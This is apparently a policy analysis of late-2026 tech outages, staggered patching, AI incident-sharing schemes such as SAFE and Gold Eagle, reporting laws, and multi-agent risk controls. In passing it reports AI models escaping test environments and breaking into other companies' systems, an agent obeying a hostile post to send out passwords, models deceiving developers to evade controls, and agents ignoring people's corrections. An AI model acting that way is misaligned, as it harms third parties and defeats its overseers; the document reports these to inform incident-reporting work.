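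| Marriott | "Technical issue" | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Defect in a July network fix | Probably not: the company installed it gradually, months earlier |
| FAA | Faulty router installation | No |

Even the NSA case depends on one official's account. The agency's wording only partly fits that account, because installing a patch is maintenance, but an emergency repair would not normally be called routine. Microsoft's fix was a patch in the broad sense, though the company has not said what it was for. The fix dated from July, so haste in November cannot have caused the defect.

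Clayton offered a broader version of the claim, in which organisations everywhere were upgrading old systems as well as patching them. That version covers the FAA, but Duffy said the contractor was replacing the copper line because it was due to go out of service, a reason unrelated to AI or newly found flaws. Changes to software and equipment also cause many outages in ordinary years, so the broader version explains the cluster only if organisations were making more changes than usual that week.

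Clayton also told Congress that there was no sign the outages were related, and that his gut feeling was that they were a coincidence. Organisations under the same pressure to patch can still each break their own systems with different patches, so their failures need not share a defect. Such pressure makes failures more likely at many organisations in the same weeks, but it does not determine which systems will fail.

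T.J. Marlin, the head of a security company, told the Los Angeles Times that outages across so many systems were statistically unlikely to be pure coincidence and pointed to a shared vendor, update or dependency. A rough calculation suggests that this goes too far, because hurried changes could also make such clusters much more likely. Suppose large organisations together have 100 outages a year that are serious enough for national news (an invented figure), at random times. The average for six days is then 1.64, and the chance of seven or more in a given six days is about 0.16%, or about once in eleven years. If hurried changes doubled the rate of outages, the chance would rise to 5%, or about three times a year.

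A moderate increase in the failure rate can therefore produce a dramatic cluster of outages even if the failing systems are unconnected. But the cluster alone does not show that the rate had risen. After the first few outages, reporters were also looking for more, and Marriott's sign-in trouble might not have made national news in another week.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, citing an unnamed person in the technology industry, said that AI programs that write and repair their own code might be overrunning older systems. No evidence has emerged to support this. Duffy said there was "no possible way" that the FAA's AI planning tool had contributed to the agency's failure, and Microsoft also ruled out AI as a cause.

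By early December only the FAA and Microsoft outages had detailed public explanations, and neither explanation supports the idea that rushed patching was the cause. The organisations whose failures might support that idea have published almost nothing. To settle the question, JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA would each need to say what they changed, why, and how long they had tested it.

If patching explains the outages, as some argue, more are likely. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told CBS on 22 November to expect a higher risk of outages for months, because organisations were patching so fast that they had less time to test, according to *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*, a news report reposted by seemorerocks (2026).

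### Patch now or wait

An organisation that installs a patch early may discover a defect in it, which organisations that wait can then avoid. But waiting leaves them exposed to attack. Each organisation's best choice therefore depends on what the others do.

Suppose two organisations use the same program, and its maker releases a patch for a serious flaw. Installing the patch immediately, without testing, carries a 10% chance of an outage that costs 10 million dollars, so the expected cost is 1 million dollars. If one organisation installs it and the other waits, the one that waits learns of any defect and avoids it. If both wait a week, each runs its own tests, which halve the chance of an outage. An attack on an unpatched organisation would cost it 20 million dollars. The chance of an attack during that week is 1% if attackers are slow and 10% if they are fast.

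The table gives each organisation's expected cost in millions of dollars. The last column shows a wait of one day, which is too short for useful tests.

| Choice | Slow attackers, one-week wait | Fast attackers, one-week wait | Fast attackers, one-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patch now | 1.0 each | 1.0 each | 1.0 each |
| One patches now, the other waits | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.0 and 0.3 |
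| Both wait | 0.7 each | 2.5 each | 1.3 each |

When attackers are slow, each organisation does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait, at a combined cost of 1.4 million dollars. If one went first, the combined cost would fall to 1.2 million, but that organisation would pay 1.0 million instead of 0.7 million. The other would save 0.5 million, so it could pay the first 0.4 million and both would be better off.

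When attackers are fast and the wait is one week, each organisation again does better by patching now, whatever the other does. Neither has tested the patch, so there is a 10% chance that both fail on the same day, compared with 5% when both waited and tested. Faster attacks have doubled the chance of simultaneous failure, even though both organisations chose sensibly.

Rushing is also cheapest for the two organisations combined, but the table leaves out their customers' losses. If the two are banks, a customer who cannot pay through one may be able to use the other, unless both are down. Suppose a joint outage costs customers 30 million dollars more than a single one. If both banks patch now, a 10% chance of a joint outage adds 3 million to the expected cost, bringing it to 5 million, compared with 3 million if one bank waits. Neither bank would choose to wait, because the benefit goes to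 customers. A full comparison would also include what customers lose when attackers break into the bank that waited.

If one organisation patches first and the other waits a day, their combined cost is 1.3 million dollars instead of 2 million. But each would rather go second, and without an agreement they may both patch immediately or both wait. If they took turns going first, each would pay about 0.65 million per patch on average. The right response to faster attacks may therefore be to shorten the gap between organisations and fix the order in which they patch.

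This works only for defects that appear quickly and in the same way everywhere. A gap of a few days would not have exposed Microsoft's July defect. L3Harris's thousands of successful upgrades did not reveal what would happen at a site with a faulty fibre line.

### What a staged rollout between organisations would need

In a staged rollout, an update goes out gradually, as Microsoft's July fix did. One manager can set the order within a company, but across companies someone would have to decide who goes first, and the first group would need compensation or an assurance that others will take a turn. Organisations that can substitute for one another, such as large banks or competing cloud providers, should be in different groups so that a bad patch cannot stop them all at once.

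The first group would also have to report both failures and successful installations within hours, because a lack of reports could mean either that a patch works or that nobody has installed it yet. The reports would need to name the patch and describe the systems it ran on. Apple's statement that an internal update had failed would not help another company decide what to postpone. The US government's clearinghouse for software flaws might be able to collect such reports, if companies were willing to send them.

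Keeping a flaw secret during a staged rollout is difficult. If the software's maker publishes a patch on the first day, attackers can study it while the later groups wait. The maker could give it privately to the first group, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and news of the PHP flaws leaked early even without a staged rollout. The later groups would need temporary protection, such as limiting access to a site or switching off the vulnerable feature. After its own failure, the FAA switched off the suspect function on about 60 similar routers while it looked for the cause.

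An organisation that waits its turn to patch and is then attacked may face lawsuits or questions from regulators about why it left a known flaw open. That risk would be smaller if regulators had accepted the patching order beforehand. Deadlines could also depend on the flaw and the system. The Observer article recommends giving each system a risk rating, so that a payments platform and an internal reporting tool do not have the same deadline. Since attackers have used only about 1.4% of the flaws published in 2026, most patches could probably wait for ordinary tests, which would leave staff more time for the urgent ones.

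## Sharing information about AI failures: the SAFE proposal, Gold Eagle and reporting laws

Taking turns to patch works only if whoever goes first tells the others what happened, and companies rarely volunteer this. The September outages remain largely unexplained, and Microsoft's detailed account of its November failure was unusual. Several recent schemes and laws are meant to get AI companies to share more, but nearly all of them deal with attacks, dangerous behaviour by AI systems or disasters, and they mostly don't cover ordinary breakdowns like those of September.

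### Why companies keep quiet

A company that explains a failure frankly gives its rivals material for sales pitches and gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. If a post-incident report admits that engineers skipped a test, a customer who lost money can use the admission in court, so a cautious lawyer will want to publish as little as possible. A provider may also have promised its customers and suppliers not to discuss their business, which could be why SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them.

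Competition law can discourage rivals from sharing information. In 2014 the two US antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law, because it is very different from prices, output and business plans. Details of leased data centres and spare capacity would help to show whether two AI providers might fail together, but they are much closer to business plans, so providers would want legal advice before sharing them.

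Publishing too early can also help attackers. After the early leak of the PHP flaws in October, a researcher published a reconstruction of the bug before a patch existed, according to the security company Akamai (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026). Akamai says attacks began before most administrators knew there was anything to repair. Security specialists mark sensitive reports with labels ranging from "named recipients only" to "anyone", but the labels have no legal force and work only while everyone respects them.

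The risk of helping attackers is a better reason to keep quiet about software flaws than about outages. Once OpenAI had fixed its routing error, describing it publicly would probably not have helped an attacker much. A public map of which AI services stop when one building loses power would help more, so it may be worth sharing some details of a common-cause failure only within a small group.

### When sharing pays

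Companies would share too little even if disclosure carried no legal or commercial risk, because most of the benefit goes to others, who can check their own systems for the same fault. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models this problem. When firms share security information, each spends less on security because it gets part of its protection from the others' work. Each can reach its old level of security at a lower cost, so sharing can leave every firm better off. But a firm does better still if it uses the others' information and withholds its own. Without a further incentive to share, firms underinvest in security.

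A simple model with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that two firms each face an expected yearly loss, in millions of dollars, of

9/(1 + p)

where p is the firm's protection. A firm's own spending counts fully towards p. If the other firm shares what it learns, half of that firm's spending counts too. Sharing costs a firm 0.2 million a year in staff time and legal checks. The firms first decide whether to share and then how much to spend.

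Each firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of losses. This happens when 9/(1 + p)² = 1, so p is 2 and the expected loss is 3 million. Information from the other firm reduces the amount of protection that a firm has to buy for itself:

| A firm's position | Own spending | Expected loss | Cost of sharing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm shares | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
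| Both share | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 4.53 |
| It shares, the other does not | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| It keeps quiet, the other shares | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

Both firms are better off if both share than if neither does. But each firm saves money by not sharing, 0.53 million if the other shares and 0.2 million if it doesn't, so neither shares. Removing the legal and staff costs would not solve the problem, because a firm whose partner shares would still pay 4.33 million if it shared and 4.0 million if it did not. Sharing lets the partner cut its spending from 2 million to 1.33 million, which leaves the firm with less to learn from the partner.

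A club can improve the incentives by passing reports only to members that file their own. A firm that files no reports then receives none and pays 5 million, compared with 4.53 million inside the club. But this rule is difficult to enforce, because a member can file reports with little detail and still read everyone else's, and the other members may never find out what it omitted.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, studied firms that also compete for customers. In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, whereas in the earlier model sharing reduced spending. The results differ largely because better security in their model attracts customers as well as preventing losses. They also found that sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are closer substitutes, and that larger firms benefit more.

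Many people can easily switch between chatbots, so this result suggests that AI providers have a lot to gain from sharing information with one another. The result is less encouraging for public disclosure, because users who read about a failure may leave. Both papers were also about security breaches rather than outages. After an outage, the people who most need an explanation may be customers choosing a backup, who have no reports of their own to offer in exchange.

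### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, a group of technology companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a club of this kind for AI incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The chipmaker NVIDIA had launched the alliance the month before to develop open security tools. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the draft's contributors. The foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, invited public comments on the draft.

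The alliance had more than 120 member organisations by then, and Amazon and Visa had recently joined, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Joining the alliance does not commit a company to file reports with SAFE, so the number of members is a poor guide to how many would take part.

The proposal came soon after OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was one of the victims.

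Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of incident that members would have to report:

- an AI system gets into another organisation's system, or exploits it, without permission;
- an AI system breaches confidential information;
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report certain near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. An operator who believed that the target was only a simulation would still have to report the incident. The deadlines, as the two outlets describe them, are:

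| Time limit | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The 30-day report is the only one outsiders would be sure to see, but it has a broad exception for "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company worried about a lawsuit could probably use that exception to delay publication.

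Members would also preserve evidence, including the agent's prompts, tool calls and permissions, and a full timeline. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) adds that the evidence could include dependencies on other companies, and that reviewers would ask whether a cloud, data or tool supplier had invalidated a control the member relied on. Over time, such reviews could reveal that several members' incidents began with the same supplier, which no member could learn from its own logs.

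SAFE would share its findings as tests, detection rules and recommended settings. It would have independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as observers without control.

The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. This put SAFE's development under a neutral host, but SAFE was still a proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic remained outside the alliance, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. Their absence matters because their models caused the incidents that prompted the draft.

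Both companies had joined Akrites, a programme the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June to repair flaws in widely used open-source software, so neither objects to working with the foundation in general. Reporting a flaw in somebody else's program carries much less legal and commercial risk than reporting that one's own model broke into another company.

All the triggers Axios lists involve an AI system doing something it should not. If an agent on Moltbook obeyed a hostile post and sent out its owner's passwords, a member that ran the agent would have to report it. The thefts of keys through LiteLLM would mostly fall outside the list because people carried them out with conventional malware. The September outages would fall outside it too, unless the undisclosed cause in Memphis turned out to involve an AI system acting without permission.

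SAFE also offers no formal legal protection to companies that report. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence SAFE asks members to preserve. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been little resistance and that people wanted to share. But the companies most exposed to lawsuits are not yet members.

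### What aviation reporting protects

SAFE's supporters compare it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for US aviation. ASRS grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

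The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can file reports. NASA's staff remove identifying details, warn the people who can correct a hazard, and put many of the reports in a public database.

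The immunity that comes with a report is narrower than people often suppose. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
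- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that the software around an AI agent could act as its flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. This comparison mixes two separate parts of aviation safety. ASRS collects written accounts, mostly of events that did no harm, while a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, uses flight recorders to investigate accidents.

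US law protects those investigations by barring parties in a damages suit from using the board's accident reports as evidence and by limiting their access to cockpit voice recordings before trial. SAFE would ask companies to keep the equivalent of those recordings and publish findings, but the companies would have neither protection.

Some features of ASRS should transfer well to AI. People may trust a recipient without enforcement powers more than a regulator, and reports of near misses can help others learn before anyone is hurt. In the Trivy case, it would also have been useful to warn competitors before the attack reached LiteLLM.

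Anonymity would be much harder to achieve than in aviation, where a pilot who reports misreading an instruction can remain unidentified among hundreds of thousands of others. Only a few companies run very large AI models, and the public can see when their services fail. If an anonymous report described a three-hour fault at a leased data centre on a morning when two chatbots went down, most readers could guess which companies were involved.

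Pilots and AI providers also have different reasons to fear reporting. Pilots want to keep their licences, so a promise from the FAA matters a lot to them. Providers have more to fear from customers and courts, and a regulator's promise would do little about either. The ASRS model would suit individual engineers better, but they may fear being fired or accused of breaking a confidentiality agreement, so they would need protection from their employers as well as from the government.

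*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven ways such systems differ, including who reports, whether harm must already have happened and whether reporting is compulsory. ASRS is voluntary and mostly concerns near misses, but it operates alongside compulsory accident investigations. SAFE would have to both collect near-miss reports and investigate accidents, with no power to compel anyone outside its membership.

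### The 2015 Act and its expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives US companies some of the protection that SAFE lacks. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats and defences, provided they follow the Act's rules. It also lets competitors exchange such information without breaking antitrust law, and provides for confidentiality and some protection from regulators, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

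The Act protects the sharing of information about efforts to harm a computer system without authorisation. A description of how an escaped AI agent got past another company's defences would probably qualify, but an account of an overloaded gateway or a routing error probably would not, since neither involves an attack. The protection doesn't extend to the conduct that the company describes, so a customer could still sue over the original failure.

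Even this limited protection is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Act was originally set to end on 30 September 2025, but Congress has extended it for short periods. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). After another lapse, companies could still share information legally, but they could not rely on the Act's protections for new exchanges. Their lawyers may not want to base a long-term programme on a law with a few weeks left to run.

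The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the extension in the final bill. Rand Paul, chair of the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

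On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a vote on a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the parties were still negotiating over its contents, including money for the war with Iran. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, so the sharing law's future may depend on an unrelated dispute.

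### Gold Eagle and the other sharing groups

The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse collects reports of software flaws, especially those that AI systems find. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and it opened on 14 July, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The White House (2026) says the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) work on it with companies and open-source groups.

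Reports come in through VINCE, an online system at Carnegie Mellon University. Software then helps to check whether each flaw is real, combine duplicate reports and decide which flaws are most urgent. The results go to the organisations that use the affected software and the people who can repair it. When several AI systems find the same bug, combining their reports could save the software's maintainers from investigating it several times.

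Participation is voluntary, and most people who find a flaw will probably still go straight to the software's maker. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, doubts that the Carnegie Mellon team has enough analysts, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Without enough of them, reports might wait weeks or months. She warns that a central store of unrepaired flaws would also attract hackers. Alex Stamos, security chief at another company, thinks private groups already do the job well and sees no need for a government version.

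Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government has not named the participating companies, though Anthropic said it would take part. Experts quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* expect the scheme's success to depend on companies' willingness to contribute. Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now, because without one nobody will be able to tell whether the clearinghouse helped.

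Gold Eagle does not take reports of active incidents, which Wiley advises companies to send through existing channels. Its published purpose also does not cover outages or near misses. Its described functions include distributing patches, but not collecting the reports of failed patches that a staged rollout would need. Having Gold Eagle collect these reports might be easier than creating a new body to do it, because Gold Eagle already has to track which patch fixes which flaw.

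A separate proposal, in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, would create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, electricity companies and other industries already have such centres, where members exchange warnings about cyber threats. The Action Plan set no opening date for the AI-ISAC, and Wiley's survey of the options available to companies in September 2026 does not include it, which suggests that it was not yet operating.

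The leading AI developers have their own arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the forum announced a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities unique to the most advanced AI. Examples of such capabilities in the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* are help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and model autonomy. The forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that the system is in use.

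The agreement does not seem to cover a power failure in a data centre, because that kind of failure is not unique to advanced AI. Still, the forum could be a good place to start, since its members have already agreed on how to exchange sensitive information with competitors. Extending the agreement to shared suppliers would probably be quicker than negotiating a new one. Members would need new advice on competition law, because details of suppliers and capacity are more commercially sensitive than a description of an attack.

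### What the law requires

Voluntary sharing and legal reporting serve different purposes. NIST's slides for a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority about an event that meets a set definition. Information about an incident can therefore be useful to other companies even if the incident falls below the legal threshold for reporting. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about near misses in an issue brief from the same month.

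The main AI laws set that threshold high:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Original start date 2 August 2026; affected by plans to delay the high-risk rules |
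| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

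Article 73 applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps to control an electricity grid. The provider must report before the deadline if it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. It must also investigate and correct the problem. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. During such a delay, Article 73 has little practical effect because few systems are subject to the high-risk rules.

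Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty applies directly to large language models, but it uses the same definition of a serious incident, so the harm must still be severe.

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. Three require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property losses, from certain kinds of conduct by a model, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An outage that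 causes only financial losses therefore doesn't qualify, however large it is.

The public will see little of what companies report in California. The state's public records law doesn't cover the reports, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. If only one or two incidents occur in a year, even a summary may have to be vague.

A broader federal rule on cyber incidents is close to completion. As proposed, it would require about 316,000 organisations in critical industries to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The final version went to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. Companies do not have to report until the rule takes effect. Federal law defines such an incident as something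 that endangers a system "without lawful authority", so a company's own faulty update would probably not count.

### Whether the September outages would qualify

On the public evidence, none of the AI laws required a report about the outages of 3 September. Chatbots are not high-risk systems in themselves, a failure of a few hours is reversible, and no one has linked the outages to a death or serious injury. A report could be required if a hospital's high-risk system depended on one of the models and a patient came to harm. But Article 73 would place that duty on the provider of the hospital's system, which might know only that the cause was an "infrastructure issue".

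Laws about ordinary computing services come closer. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, cloud providers must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notice. An incident can count as significant if it limits the service for more than an hour for 5% of its EU users or one million of them, whichever is fewer. Claude's errors lasted nearly three hours in the middle of the European afternoon. Anthropic would have had to report them if enough users lost access and if Claude counts as a cloud service under the directive, which lawyers could dispute. The authorities do not normally publish these reports, so customers might not know that one existed.

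The EU also has a rule for financial firms, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Since January 2025, it has required them to report major computer incidents, including those that start at a supplier, and to keep a register of their technology contracts for their supervisors. Supervisors can compare the registers to see how many banks rely on the same provider. As with the consolidated audit trail for US share trading, an authority can combine records that no single firm could assemble. But the registers describe contracts, so they might not show that two AI providers run some of their models in the same building.

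US telephone companies have worked under a simpler rule for years. They must report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) any outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the minutes lost. On OpenAI's shortest account, ChatGPT's fault in September lasted 34 minutes. Under the same rule it would have been reportable if it affected

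900,000 / 34 ≈ 26,500 users

Downdetector alone received more than 340,000 complaints. Some people may have complained more than once, but an outage of that size would almost certainly pass the test. Nobody would have to show that it injured anyone, that an attacker caused it or that a model misbehaved.

A rule like this for large AI services would have to require companies to report causes and suppliers as well as duration. If SpaceXAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had each filed a report, one regulator could have checked whether Memphis was the common cause and whether displaced users had overloaded ChatGPT. But the FCC has presumed outage reports to be confidential since 2004, partly because they could help someone plan an attack. If an AI regulator also kept reports confidential, it would know the share of downtime that two providers have in common. A customer choosing a backup would still have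 to guess at it, unless the regulator published that figure without the details behind it.

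## Reliability engineering when nobody controls the whole network: the Australian framework of August 2026

Reporting rules help people learn from a failure, but preventing the next one requires someone with the authority to change the systems involved. When those systems belong to several companies, there may be no such person. On 10 August 2026 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which it had commissioned from Gradient Institute. The paper sorts safeguards for AI agents by who can apply them.

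### One owner, a shared agreement or neither

The framework has three tiers, which depend on the rules that bind every agent in a system:

| Tier | Who can apply controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Fixed message formats, checks of the final result, a shutdown that reaches every agent |
| Several organisations share an agreement | Each organisation for its own agents; the group or a marketplace operator for the rest | Common definitions, joint tests, signed logs, automatic pauses |
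| Open environment | Each organisation for its own agents; nobody for the whole | Spending limits, narrow permissions, distrust of unknown agents |

An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to use its agents, regardless of how capable they are. An organisation can change tier without noticing. For example, a company might build a customer-service agent for people, and then a customer sends their own agent to ask for a refund.

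When one organisation owns the whole network, almost every control is available. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage lets agents based on different companies' models work together. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with its name, and the others took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing which agent had made the file, and from what evidence, could have exposed the mistake. Sage could have required such labels because it ran the whole environment, and it eventually banned the o3 agent.

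Under a shared agreement, no participant has that much power. The companies can agree in a contract on what terms mean, how to settle disputes and when to test their systems together. To enforce some of these rules, they also need shared software, such as a register of agents' identities and a log in which each company signs its own entries. Gradient Institute compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems under international rules. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customers' data.

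In an open environment, an organisation can restrict its agent to a few safe actions, or let it do more but deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on infrastructure that mostly does not exist yet. For example, no widely trusted body issues identities to agents, so one agent can pose as many and give itself good reviews (a Sybil attack). No single operator can stop a failure that is spreading across several platforms, and one that tried might be liable for the interruption, because its legal position is unclear.

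The framework shows who could act, but it does not estimate how often each failure happens or how well each control works. Much of its evidence on interactions between agents comes from simulations. The second and third tiers also describe arrangements that were still uncommon in mid-2026, when the companies Gradient Institute consulted rarely connected agents to one another by design. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

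### Why two firms may both stay unprotected

When nobody can impose a control, companies will use it only if they think it is worth paying for. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this decision using airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. Screening therefore improves safety less when other airlines do not screen.

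In their model, two firms each choose whether to pay c for protection. An unprotected firm has probability p of being harmed by a failure that starts in its own systems, and probability q of passing a failure on to its partner. Protection prevents both, but not failures that arrive from the partner. A firm that suffers a failure loses L, and a second failure adds no further loss.

Let L be 1,000 (in thousands of dollars), p 0.1, q 0.2 and c 90. Here q can be larger than p because a firm may pass on an error that does it no harm, such as a wrong price. Each firm's expected cost is:

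| Firm's choice | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 90 | 90 + 200 = 290 |
| Do not protect | 100 | 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 |

If the partner protects, protection saves the firm pL, or 100, which is more than its cost of 90. If the partner does not, a failure may arrive anyway, and protection saves only

pL(1 − q) = 80

which is less than its cost. Each firm therefore does best by copying the other. If both protect, each pays 90. If neither does, each pays 280, yet neither can save money by changing its choice alone.

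This differs from the earlier information-sharing example, where a firm gained by keeping quiet whatever the other did. When protection costs 90, a firm will protect itself as long as it is convinced that its partner will too. If protection cost 150, each firm would save money by not protecting, even when the other did. Both would still be better off if both protected, at 150 each, than if neither did, at 280 each. But an assurance would no longer be enough, so someone would have to pay or compel them to protect.

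One firm can sometimes change the outcome for both. If protection costs one firm 75, that firm will buy it whatever its partner does, because 75 is below 80. The partner, whose cost is still 90, then finds protection worthwhile too. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for such tipping among firms that differ from one another.

Adding more firms can make the problem much worse, depending on how the failure spreads. A bomb in a transferred bag can destroy only one aircraft, but a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. The table applies Kunreuther and Heal's formulas for the two cases to the same p, q and L. It shows the most that a firm would pay for protection if no other firm had any:

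| Number of firms | Failure can reach only one other firm | Failure can reach every other firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 81 | 41 |
| 10 | 82 | 13 |
| 20 | 82 | 1.4 |

A wrong order sent to one supplier belongs in the middle column, and a malicious software package, like the altered versions of LiteLLM, belongs in the last column. There, a firm has almost no reason to protect itself if the other 19 firms are unprotected, but it would pay up to 100 for protection if they were all protected.

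The result changes if protection also blocks failures that come from outside. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015) finds only one stable outcome in such games. In the two-firm example, this protection costs a firm 90 and prevents an expected loss of 280 if its partner is unprotected, or 100 if its partner is protected, so the firm should buy it in either case. According to Kunreuther and Heal, El Al was the only airline in 2002 that screened bags transferred from other airlines.

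A company can therefore start with safeguards that check what it receives, such as limits on prices and quantities, since these may pay for themselves whatever its partners do. It needs an agreement with those partners to deal with errors that it cannot recognise on arrival. The model assumes that firms know p and q, but companies using AI agents usually do not. Most research on these games also assumes that each firm decides alone, although *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) notes that organisations do cooperate against shared risks.

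### Contracts, insurance, standards and fines

A contract can give the two firms the assurance they need. Each promises to protect its systems if the other does, and each can inspect the other's. If protection costs 90, neither firm gains by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. But the contract does not bind a supplier's own suppliers, and a small customer of a large AI provider usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.

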